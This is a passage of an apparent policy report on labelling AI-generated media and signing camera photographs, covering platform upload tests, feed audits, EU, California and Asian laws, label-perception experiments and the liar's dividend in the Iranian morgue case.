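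The simplest test appears in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In October 2025 the newspaper made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that its manifest identified it as AI-generated, and posted it with default settings on eight platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and X. All eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open.

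In the same month, Indicator published a larger audit. It had made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read manifests but sometimes use the information only internally.

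Two later tests allow a comparison by platform. In March 2026 Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
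| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram's improvement looks real, though its exact size is uncertain because the September test used different generators and far fewer files. But Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three companies whose tools Indicator had used. Indicator had also found in March that Meta wasn't attaching manifests to its own AI images, and that the upload device could affect whether a file got a label.

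In September, the four platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Seven of the 59 were Luma files with no machine-readable mark, and the platforms labelled two of them anyway, presumably using another detection method. Of the 52 files that did have a readable mark, the platforms labelled 34 (65%).

The failures followed no obvious rule. All seven Gemini uploads got a label. TikTok failed to label both OpenAI files, and YouTube failed to label the videos from OpenAI and Grok, even though these files had manifests and both platforms say they read manifests. In March, YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC. The September result may differ because the video came from OpenAI's site for developers, or because YouTube's detection had become less reliable.

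Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts wherever the platform allowed. Most of the original manifests and other metadata were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still find the signals they check for. This agrees with the laboratory results on watermarks, although only four of the 17 files contained SynthID and the researchers could download at most nine copies of those. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, which would help the next platform that receives the file.

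A platform can read a manifest, add a label, and discard the manifest. The viewer has to trust the label, because the evidence behind it is missing from the posted copy. If the picture has a watermark, the viewer can also save it and run it through a public detector.

None of these tests included a signed camera photograph. Platforms that discard AI manifests probably discard camera manifests too, since both have the same format. Camera-signed photographs also usually have no watermark as a backup. Platforms are also less likely to display capture signatures than AI labels. YouTube and Google Search can tell viewers that a camera captured a file, and Meta plans such labels on Instagram, according to daily.dev. TikTok, Pinterest and X use manifests only for labels about AI. A photographer who pays Sony to sign a picture may find that most people see it on a platform that doesn't display the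 signature.

### What viewers see in ordinary feeds

In the upload tests, nobody had tried to remove the marks. To find out what happens to other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. They searched for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "war", "storm" and "trump", and five connected with AI. They then examined 500 posts by hand for deepfakes, by which they mean realistic AI content that viewers might take for a genuine recording.

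Among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches, the researchers found 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of these, or 33%, had an AI label. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%. Labels were more common on posts from the AI-related searches, perhaps because people who add a tag such as "madewithai" aren't trying to hide their use of AI. Among the deepfakes with visible view counts, the median was 160,000 views.

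The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. They found no clear signs in five posts that carried a platform's AI label. A platform with access to a hidden mark can evidently catch some AI-made content that careful viewers can't.

Combining the two parts of the study gives a rough estimate of how many deepfakes arrived with a readable mark. If platforms label 65% of files that arrive with one, and 33% of the deepfakes were labelled, then about half of the deepfakes would have arrived with a mark (0.33/0.65). The true share is probably lower, because creators apply some labels themselves. Across all the posts collected, creators had applied 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok.

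People scrolling past a labelled post may not see the label. Only 60% of AI labels on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were directly visible. The others appeared only in the post's description. Some posts also had a visible mark in the picture itself, such as a company's logo or a written notice. Rijsbosch and colleagues found such marks in 31 of 141 posts with AI-made or computer-rendered content, but in 14 of those 31 the mark was only a small Gemini sign in the corner, which Google now lets users remove.

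Labelling has probably still improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, in which about half of AI content on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram had a label. Creators applied most of these labels, but platforms now apply a larger share themselves. YouTube introduced a new internal detection system in May 2026, and its labels were much more common on posts from the following months.

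Better labelling could also bring more mistakes. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when a label wrongly describes human-made work as AI-generated. On other platforms, a photographer with a wrongly labelled picture may have no formal way to get the label corrected.

### Multiplying the losses

The share of files that viewers see with a label is

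*m* × *s* × *d*

where *m* is the share with a mark when someone makes them, *s* is the share of those that still have it on reaching the platform, and *d* is the share of those that the platform labels. The table applies this to AI-made and authentic files. Only one of the inputs comes from a measurement.

| | *m* | *s* | *d* | Seen with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made files | 0.80 (assumed) | 0.60 (assumed) | 0.65 (September upload test) | 31% |
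| Authentic files, few cameras sign | 0.02 (assumed) | 0.60 (assumed) | 0.20 (assumed) | 0.24% |
| Authentic files, half of cameras sign | 0.50 (assumed) | 0.60 (assumed) | 0.20 (assumed) | 6% |

Out of 1,000 AI-made files, 800 start with a mark, 480 reach the platform with it, and 312 get a label. That 31.2% is close to the 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in feeds, but many other combinations of *m* and *s* would fit equally well. Out of 1,000 authentic files, 20 start with a signature, 12 reach the platform with it, and two or three get a label.

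At present, platforms could do much more for AI marking than for capture signing. If they labelled every marked file that reached them, viewers would see labels on 480 of the 1,000 AI-made files but on only 12 of the authentic ones. Capture signing also needs new devices, which take years to replace the old ones.

New devices wouldn't be enough either. Under the first two rows of the table, if half of all files are AI-made, an unlabelled file has a 0.41 chance of being AI-made. That chance would rise only to 0.42 if half of all cameras began signing and platforms changed nothing. If platforms instead kept and displayed every capture signature, it would rise to 0.58, and 500 of the 1,000 authentic files would reach viewers with proof of their origin, rather than 60.

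## Incentives and legal duties to mark

Platforms and manufacturers could give viewers many more marks than they do now. Whether they will depends on who benefits from a mark and who pays for it, and these are often different parties.

### Who gains and who pays

Photographers and newsrooms have the clearest reason to want capture signatures. A freelancer selling pictures of a riot competes with people who can generate such pictures, and a signature lets an editor check the file on arrival, regardless of what social networks later do to it. But photographers and newsrooms pay for new cameras and licences, and staff need time to handle signed files.

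Camera and phone makers can advertise signing as a feature, but they were slow to see it that way. Gregory recalls that he and his colleagues talked to many large technology companies about verifiable capture, including Apple in about 2016, but "were too early". Generative AI has since made signing a selling point. Makers still have to pay for secure hardware and certificates, and they risk embarrassment over forged signatures, which they could avoid by not offering signing. Nikon, for example, had to invalidate every certificate it had issued.

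An AI company's customers may prefer unmarked output. An advertising agency, for instance, might not want clients to know that it used a generator. Fábrega and colleagues doubt that disclosure suits AI companies' business interests, because the companies may expect it to discourage use of their tools. They cite reports that OpenAI decided in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text, partly because usage might fall. But OpenAI began attaching manifests to its images that same year, so the pressure not to mark must vary by product. Customers probably mind a mark less when they can't see it, which would explain why Google now lets them remove its visible watermark but not the hidden one.

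Some AI companies also gain from marking. Google benefits if other companies adopt its watermark, because its detector then becomes more useful. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists five partners, including the speech company ElevenLabs.

Platforms earn money from posts that people watch, whether or not AI made them. Labels cost money, can annoy the people who post, and are sometimes wrong. But a platform full of fakes could lose users and advertisers. Google and Meta have mixed motives, since they run generators as well as platforms.

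Ordinary users would benefit from reliable marks, but few are likely to choose a phone or social network for that reason. Many also want to touch up a holiday photograph without getting an AI label. Deceivers benefit from low coverage under either strategy.

### Two adoption problems

A camera maker gains little from signing if platforms don't display signatures, and a platform gains little from displaying them if few photographs have one. A simple model shows how adoption can get stuck. Let *q* be the share of genuine photographs that cameras sign, and *h* the share of viewing that happens on platforms that display signatures. A maker adds signing if

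*b* + *Bh* > *C*

where *C* is the cost, *b* is the gain from buyers such as newsrooms that check files themselves, and *B* is the further gain if every platform displayed signatures. A platform displays them if

*Gq* > *K*

where *K* is its cost and *G* is its gain if every photograph were signed.

Suppose *b* = 1, *B* = 10, *C* = 3, *G* = 20 and *K* = 2. Makers then have a reason to adopt only if *h* is above 0.2, and platforms only if *q* is above 0.1. If *h* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.02, neither group has a reason to adopt. Yet with full adoption, makers would gain 11 at a cost of 3, and platforms would gain 20 at a cost of 2. A large enough push on either side could start adoption that then continues by itself.

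The model assumes that all makers are alike, all platforms are alike, and each company decides alone. Google doesn't fit, because it makes phones and owns YouTube. It can both sign and display, which may be why it has gone further than most companies with both.

Economists have a more optimistic result, known as unravelling. If honest sellers can prove the quality of their goods for free, buyers become suspicious of anyone who offers no proof, so nearly every honest seller ends up offering it. Capture signing could spread the same way once viewers came to expect it. But the argument fails if proof is expensive or some honest people can't get it, and both are true of capture signatures today. Deceivers can therefore pass as honest people who have no way to sign.

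AI marking has a different problem. In a hypothetical market, two similar AI services each earn 100 when neither marks its output. If only one starts marking, it loses 10 to its rival, so they earn 90 and 110. If both mark, they earn 98 each, because a few customers switch to open models. Each service therefore earns more by not marking, whether its rival marks (110 instead of 98) or doesn't (100 instead of 90).

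Each service loses only 2 under a law that binds both, so a company that would never mark alone might accept one. But each company would still have an incentive to stop marking even if everyone else complied, so regulators would have to keep enforcing a duty to mark AI output. A duty to sign photographs or display their provenance might become unnecessary once enough companies were doing so.

Such laws have been hard to pass. Fábrega and colleagues collected 43 legislative documents on the subject, mostly American, from 2022 to the start of 2025, and only seven had become law.

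### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI-made media but not camera recordings. Providers, which build generators, must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format. Deployers, which use generators professionally, must visibly label deepfakes, a term that can include a realistic portrait of a person who doesn't exist.

Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. That grace period is now over (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

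A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains how to comply. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes what it asks of providers:

- Most output should have two marks, a signed and time-stamped metadata record and a hidden watermark.
- The provider should offer a detection tool, normally free of charge.
- Its AI systems should try to keep any marks already on the files that users put into them.
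- Its terms of use should forbid people to remove marks, and it should not sell tools for that purpose.

The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026) says that only C2PA meets its criteria.

Signing the code has some legal advantages. In July the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate for showing compliance. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) explains that regulators will mainly monitor whether signatories follow the code, and may treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way and may receive more requests for information.

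By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026), but only 103 had signed the section on marking and detection. Some of those 103 sell marking or detection tools and don't run a generator. Google, Meta and OpenAI are the only companies on the list whose tools were among the ten popular AI tools that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested in September. Black Forest Labs, whose image models many other businesses use, had also signed, but Stability AI had not. The law still applies to companies that haven't signed, and some of them already attach manifests.

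Fines don't affect every company equally. If a provider expects to lose a share *L* of its turnover by marking, and the chance of a maximum fine is *p*, the fine alone gives it a reason to comply when

0.03*p* > *L*

A company that sells only AI images and would lose 1% of its turnover by marking them has a financial reason to do so only if *p* is above one in three. For a large technology company that would lose 0.01%, *p* only has to be above one in 300. Fines therefore put more pressure on large companies with many products, which were already more likely to mark their output, than on specialist image services.

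### California

California's AI Transparency Act is the most relevant law for comparing the two strategies, because it covers generators, platforms and cameras. Legislators passed it in 2024 and have since expanded it twice.

The duties for generators began on 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), providers must put a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free public detection tool. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but private individuals can't sue under the Act.

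At first, these duties applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. A later law, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September, effective immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). This could make a large difference, because small apps and websites did much worse than the large AI companies in the early 2025 audit of image generators.

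The other duties come from a 2025 amendment to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and show users when it indicates that AI made a file or a camera captured it. They must not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is feasible. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the threshold is two million monthly users, and the platforms covered include search engines, file-sharing services and mass-messaging platforms as well as social networks.

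Starting in 2027, websites that offer generators' code or weights for download also may not knowingly host a generator that doesn't add the required marks. This rule is an unusual attempt to reach open-weight models through the sites that distribute them. It could remove many noncompliant models from the best-known sites, but it wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

The requirements for capture devices take effect on 1 January 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for capture-device manufacturers* says that devices must by default embed the maker's name, the device model, and the time and date of the recording. Makers must also let users choose whether to include this information.

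California places legal duties on both sides of the adoption model, starting with the platforms, which currently waste most existing marks. But the duty for cameras applies only to devices first produced for sale in 2028 or later. If people replaced a quarter of all phones each year and every replacement were covered, half of phones would comply by the end of 2029. The real figure would be lower because some people would buy older models.

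### China, India and South Korea

The Asian rules cover only AI-made media. China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms must check files for the metadata and label those that contain it. If a file has no such metadata but the platform detects traces of AI, it must label the file as suspected AI content. The measures therefore rely on AI-detection classifiers when metadata is missing, despite the classifiers' error rates.

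India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social networks must ask people whether their uploads are synthetic and take technical steps to check the answers. South Korea's AI Basic Act has required AI businesses to label generated output since January 2026, with stricter notice requirements for realistic fakes.

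| | AI-made media | Platforms | Genuine recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Machine-readable marks; visible labels on deepfakes | No marking duty for those that only host files | No duty |
| **California** | Hidden marks; visible ones optional | Must detect and show standard provenance data from 2027 | New devices must embed a record by default from 2028 |
| **China** | Visible labels and hidden metadata | Must check metadata and add labels | No duty |
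| **India** | Labels, and permanent metadata where feasible | Large networks must ask uploaders and check | No duty |
| **South Korea** | Labels | The AI Basic Act is aimed at AI businesses | No duty |

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to regulate AI marking. One practical advantage is that a few hundred companies make most AI media, while billions of people own cameras. Most jurisdictions leave capture signing to the market, even though a temporary legal push could solve its network problem.

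### Can companies comply?

The EU requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". DLA Piper notes that, according to the code, no single technique meets all four requirements for media that may spread online. The feasibility qualifier makes the duty possible to fulfil but also weakens it. California's original text similarly required hidden marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, if feasible. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no watermark can resist every attacker, so regulators will have to decide how much resistance is enough.

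Public detectors create a conflict between law and security. The EU's code and California's Act both call for free detection, but Young and colleagues advise against opening detectors to everyone without extra safeguards. The code, however, lets providers restrict detectors for watermarked text to verified experts.

Many separate detectors would also produce false alarms. If a fact-checker ran a genuine photograph through 100 independent detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

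1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

To prevent this, the code calls for a shared solution from providers by 2 February 2027. IPTC describes two options. One is a common standard for routing each query to the right detector, and the other is a public signpost in the file that shows which detector to use. A signpost would save time, but because it is public, attackers may find it easier to remove.

It is also hard to decide which edited photographs to mark. The AI Act exempts tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the input. DLA Piper lists removing a blemish, adjusting colours and increasing resolution as examples, but says that the code doesn't draw a precise line. Providers risk labelling real photographs as AI if they mark every small edit, and may miss a change that matters if they mark too few.

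A different weakness of California's camera rule is that a record can include all the required details without being secure. Ordinary Exif fields already give a camera's make and model and the time. Security depends largely on whether the state requires signed records and how well devices protect their keys. Young and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first require methods that are ready for use, then tighten the requirements as the technology improves.

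If many cheap devices signed files badly, signatures would become more common but less reliable. Suppose half of disputed files are AI-made and none of these has an AI mark. Today, 2% of the authentic files might carry a signature and one in 10,000 of the AI-made files might carry a forged one, so a signed file would have more than a 0.99 chance of being authentic. If a rushed rule raised the signed share of authentic files to 50% and of AI-made files to 5%, that chance would fall to 0.91. The chance that an unmarked file is AI-made would rise from 0.51 to 0.66.

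### Whom the duties miss

Deceivers can ignore the law or use a model that doesn't mark its output. The labelling duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act also excludes personal, non-professional use, so it doesn't require a label on a deepfake that a private person posts for fun. Images, audio and video made before 2 August 2026 don't need labels either.

Article 50 applies to complete open-source AI systems but not to components such as a standalone model, according to Reed Smith. A business that builds an app around an open model has to mark its output, but someone who runs the same model at home for private use probably doesn't. The code's first draft asked developers of open-weight models to put marks in the weights, according to Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025). WITNESS (2026) thought the second draft's requirements for such models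 were still too weak. Even under a strict rule, users could remove these marks by fine-tuning.

The largest gap in the EU's rules may be on platforms. Under the Commission's guidelines, a platform that only distributes other people's AI content isn't a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require it to label anything. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to help, and other EU laws may apply to them. But if platforms kept discarding manifests, viewers would see few labels even if providers followed the code perfectly. California's 2027 rule addresses this directly, so comparing California with the EU over the next few years should show how much platform duties matter.

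### Objections to signing every recording

A law that makes signing the default could expose people who record abuses. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. Even the few details that California requires could identify someone. If 200 people filmed a police operation and only two of them used a particular phone model, the model's name would narrow the list to those two.

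C2PA's supporters reply that identity is optional and that software can redact sensitive details. The first point is a good answer to the fear that every signature must carry a name, since Google's and Apple's systems let a device sign without naming its owner. Gregory credits Apple with separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity. Redaction is a weaker safeguard. The World Privacy Forum notes that some parts of a manifest can't be redacted and that redacted information may sometimes still be accessible. Companies that build products on the standard could also ignore its privacy guidance, and some rights holders want creators' identities to stay attached to their work.

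A photographer can keep the signed original private, publish a copy without the manifest, and show the original to an editor or a court if someone disputes the picture. This protects a cautious witness but gives ordinary viewers nothing to check. It also requires photographers to know that their phones add a manifest and how to remove it.

The same concern arose when the EU drafted rules for AI marks. WITNESS objected that the second draft lacked explicit privacy guidance for signed metadata, and that companies would disagree about what counted as personal data. The final code, as quoted by IPTC, encourages richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information", except when such information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. This guidance answers at least part of the objection.

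A second objection is that signing excludes people without recent devices. Gillmor and Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, ask whether viewers will dismiss a video of abuse by the authorities because the person who filmed it lives in a poor area and can't afford a phone that signs. California's default would help as phones that sign became old and cheap, but that takes years. Apps such as ProofMode, which Gregory's organisation helped to develop, can add verifiable records without a special camera, but an app on an old phone can't protect its key and pixels as well as new hardware does. Young and colleagues suggest that validators explore showing different security levels. Videos from old phones would then get a lower rating instead of none, though some viewers might still treat that rating as a reason for doubt.

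Gillmor and Stanley also fear that a few companies will decide whose media counts as authentic. They imagine an editing program that a creative child writes at home. Viewers cannot know whether the child will protect the signing key, so they end up trusting only software from companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple. Supporters answer that C2PA is an open standard with free, open-source tools. The child's program could use these tools to create a valid manifest, but the manifest would not be trusted.

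Keeping several lists of accepted signers for different purposes would be a better compromise than opening one list to everyone, because forgers look for the weakest signer that validators accept. A newsroom could accept signatures from local photographers it knows, for example, while a public validator applied stricter rules. This would reduce the power of any single gatekeeper, but validators would disagree more often about the same file.

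AI marks raise fewer of these problems for witnesses, who don't need such marks in order to be believed. But AI marks can still concentrate power. If most AI companies adopt SynthID, viewers will depend on Google to run the detector fairly, correct its mistakes and keep it available.

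## Experiments and cases: how people read marks and missing marks

With new laws and better platforms, viewers could see many more marks, but a mark helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In experiments, people tend to take an AI label to mean that a post is false, even though it shows only that AI was involved. Labelling some posts can also change what people believe about the unlabelled ones.

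### AI labels and belief

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested labels on both true and false posts. In April 2025 they showed 24 simulated social media posts, each with a picture and a caption, to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, and asked whether they believed each caption's main claim. Half of the pictures were AI-made and half were human-made, and half of each kind came with a true claim.

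One group saw no labels. A second group saw the words "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI-made picture. For a third group, one in three pictures was marked incorrectly, so some AI-made pictures had no label and some human-made pictures were labeled "AI-Generated".

Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims with a labelled AI picture and 82.1% of those with an unlabelled one. The table gives each group's approximate results for a typical participant and post, calculated from the rounded coefficients of the team's statistical model.

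| Share of people who believed the claim | No labels | Correct labels | A third of pictures mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made picture | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| True claim, AI-made picture | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, human-made picture | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| True claim, human-made picture | 35% | 37% | 35% |

Correct labels helped people reject false claims with AI pictures but also made them less likely to believe true ones. Participants seem to have taken the label to mean "false". When a third of the pictures were mislabelled, participants believed false claims with AI pictures about as much as they did with no labels. This is discouraging for platforms, which currently miss far more than a third of the deepfakes in some feeds.

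Höltervennhoff and colleagues also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones. If *H* is the share of true claims that a person believes and *F* the share of false ones, the measure is

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means that the person can't tell the two apart. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups that saw them. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, those scores correspond to about 59% and 58% correct answers. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it would be wrong to conclude that labels do much harm overall. But they clearly didn't make people better judges of what was true.

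The balance could be better in a real feed, where AI pictures may accompany false claims more often than true ones. Correct labels lowered belief in false claims with AI pictures by about 4 percentage points and belief in true ones by about 8. If *s* is the share of AI-illustrated posts that make false claims, labels improve judgements of those posts when

4*s* > 8(1 − *s*)

or when *s* is above about two-thirds. The experiment set *s* at one half, and the researchers had to rewrite the captions of false posts to get enough true ones.

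### Persuasion and sharing

A label may make people believe a post less without changing their behaviour much. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on a text article, using a probability sample of British adults instead of volunteers from an online panel. The label made the article seem less accurate but had few broader effects.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether authorship labels change how much a message sways opinions. Its 1,601 American participants read AI-generated messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three cases. This makes sense for a policy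 argument, which can be good whoever wrote it, but the value of a picture presented as evidence depends on where it came from.

The wording of a label affects whether people share a post. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews experiments that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Warnings about harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

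AI marks can supply only the first kind of label automatically. A detector can establish that a picture contains a watermark, but someone still has to decide whether the post is misleading. So the labels easiest to produce at scale are probably not the ones that do most to stop fakes from spreading.

### Whether labels make unlabelled posts more believable

Research on fact-checking found an "implied truth effect" before AI labels were common. Pennycook and colleagues showed that when some false stories carry a warning, people put more trust in the stories without one, because they assume someone has checked them. AI labels could similarly make people trust unlabelled pictures more.

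Höltervennhoff and colleagues found some evidence for this. People who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. In the group with correct labels, a missing label did mean that a picture was human-made. The mistake was to infer that the claim was therefore true, when half of the claims with human-made pictures were false.

Implied truth is only one explanation. Labels may also have drawn people's attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as giving a real photograph a false caption. Either way, AI marking could make people more likely to believe that an old photograph of a flood shows a new flood, even though the detector made no error.

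Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels on news headlines and found no such spillover, although the labels reduced trust in the headlines that carried them, including true ones. Pictures may produce a stronger effect than text, but two experiments with different designs can't establish that.

### Provenance displays

A full provenance display, with a signer, a date and a list of edits, takes more effort to read than a label such as "AI-generated". Feng and colleagues (2023) tested full displays with 595 people in the United States and Britain. The extra information often led participants to doubt deceptive media, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the display described the provenance record as incomplete or invalid, participants sometimes disbelieved honest media too.

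According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants in that experiment confused the credibility of the provenance information with that of the media. A broken credential can have an innocent cause, such as an expired certificate or a crop in an app that doesn't support C2PA. If viewers read "invalid" as "fake", an honest photographer could be worse off with a broken signature than with none.

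The experiment is now more than three years old. Most of its participants probably had little experience of credentials, and displays have changed since then. Young and colleagues still see a need for research on how to show provenance in the feed itself and how to distinguish strong evidence from weak. They want C2PA to promote common display standards based on that research, so that a symbol means the same thing on every platform.

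An experiment that shows people a credential also can't establish how often they would open one on their own. The available clues suggest that few would. In five online focus groups with 18 people, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that some participants had never heard of AI labels and only a few mentioned metadata when asked how labelling might work, even though the participants were unusually comfortable with technology. Google's detector figures also suggest low use, with about one check for every 570 newly marked files.

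Credentials could still be useful if few people opened them. If 160,000 people see a picture and 1% open its credential, 1,600 people will check it, and one of them may be a journalist who can tell the others. But the remaining 158,400 viewers learn nothing from the credential directly, so the benefit depends on how well corrections spread.

### Whether signatures make unsigned photographs look fake

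If camera labels affected people the way AI labels do, people would trust signed photographs too much and unsigned ones too little. The AI-label experiments don't test this, because none of their authentic pictures carried a capture signature. Feng and colleagues' result on incomplete credentials is related, but it concerns pictures whose record was damaged, not pictures that never had one.

A direct test could use the four kinds of post from Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment and add a "captured with a camera" label to some of the human-made pictures. One version could label 2% of them and another 90%. Ideally, viewers would barely react to a missing label in the first version and become much more suspicious in the second. If they reacted equally in both, early adoption of signing would unfairly harm everyone without a new phone.

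There is a good argument for running that test soon. In the AI-label experiment, people believed only about 35% of the true claims with human-made pictures, and AI labels barely changed this. Participants knew their task was to identify false claims, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. But Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 papers, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, also found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore suggest certifying authentic information as well as labelling AI content.

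Capture signing at least addresses the more common error, but it might not correct that error, because a signature applies to the picture, not the caption. It could also lead people to believe a false caption next to a real, signed photograph.

### Habits that a short survey can't measure

The typical participant in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey finished in 10 minutes. Participants had instructions to look for false claims, a question beside every post and an easy-to-see label. Someone scrolling through a real feed may spend a few seconds on a post and never notice the label, so labels could have smaller effects outside the survey.

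The effects of AI labels could change over months of use. People who often see the labels on harmless posts may learn that "AI-generated" doesn't mean "false", which would reduce the damage to true posts but also the protection against false ones. Or they may stop noticing labels altogether. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these outcomes. Platforms could do so by giving randomly chosen users different labels for several months and recording what they share, though that wouldn't directly measure what they believe.

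Trust in the labels is already weak. Among participants who saw only correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed AI-made pictures without a label, and 48.9% thought some human-made pictures were wrongly labelled, though neither had happened. These answers may have been prompted by the questions, but they suggest people will suspect errors even in a perfect system. Most participants expected users to lose trust after even occasional mistakes. Yet 75.7% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% were against them.

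### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help people who want to deny real evidence. Researchers named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018. A politician caught on video can call it a deepfake, and the excuse is more plausible because convincing deepfakes exist.

Suppose that 95% of videos showing politicians in a scandal are real, and that every politician who appears in one denies that it is real. Because innocent and guilty politicians respond the same way, the denial gives voters no evidence, and they should remain 95% sure that a given video is real. If better generators reduce the real share to 50%, voters should be only 50% sure, so a lying politician benefits without making a better argument.

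*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested the effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a scandal involving a politician and then of the politician's response. According to Williamson's summary in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, politicians kept more support by falsely calling the story fake than by apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked with voters from different parties but worked less well when there was video of the wrongdoing.

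The result for video should reassure people who record abuses, but it may not last. In May 2024, the same researchers wrote in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* that claims that a video was a deepfake were "currently" less believable than denials of written reports. Generated video has improved a great deal since then, so voters may now find such claims more plausible, but the experiments would have to be repeated to find out.

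Schiff and colleagues proposed that a false denial could help the person making it by making voters less certain about what happened or by rallying supporters against a hostile press or opposition. Provenance can counter mainly the first effect. A valid capture signature is strong evidence as long as forgeries are much rarer than genuine signatures, but a supporter who is angry at the press may not care about it.

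A missing AI mark is a much weaker answer, because the politician can reply that the forger used a model that adds no mark. But voters may not need cryptographic proof. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the research, reports that fact-checking eliminated the liar's gains in another of the experiments. A signature could make fact-checking faster and more certain, but fact-checkers can also rely on witnesses or other recordings.

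These surveys measured the response to one denial in an artificial setting. They can't show whether a politician who dismisses recordings as deepfakes every month eventually loses credibility, or whether constant denials lead the public to distrust every recording.

### The Kahrizak morgue

Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, according to *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026). Some of the evidence came from the Kahrizak forensic centre near Tehran. *Video of bodies outside Tehran morgue raises alarm about Iran crackdown* (Euronews, 2026) describes a video, verified by AFP, of dozens of bodies in black bags and people who appeared to be relatives searching among them.

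An AI-made picture of hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue spread widely. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) reports that after the picture was exposed as fake, government supporters used it to cast doubt on a real photograph of a woman at the same morgue. They didn't have to find anything wrong with the real photograph. Global Voices' *Iran’s internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which people defending the crackdown on protesters called authentic videos "fake", "old" or AI-generated.

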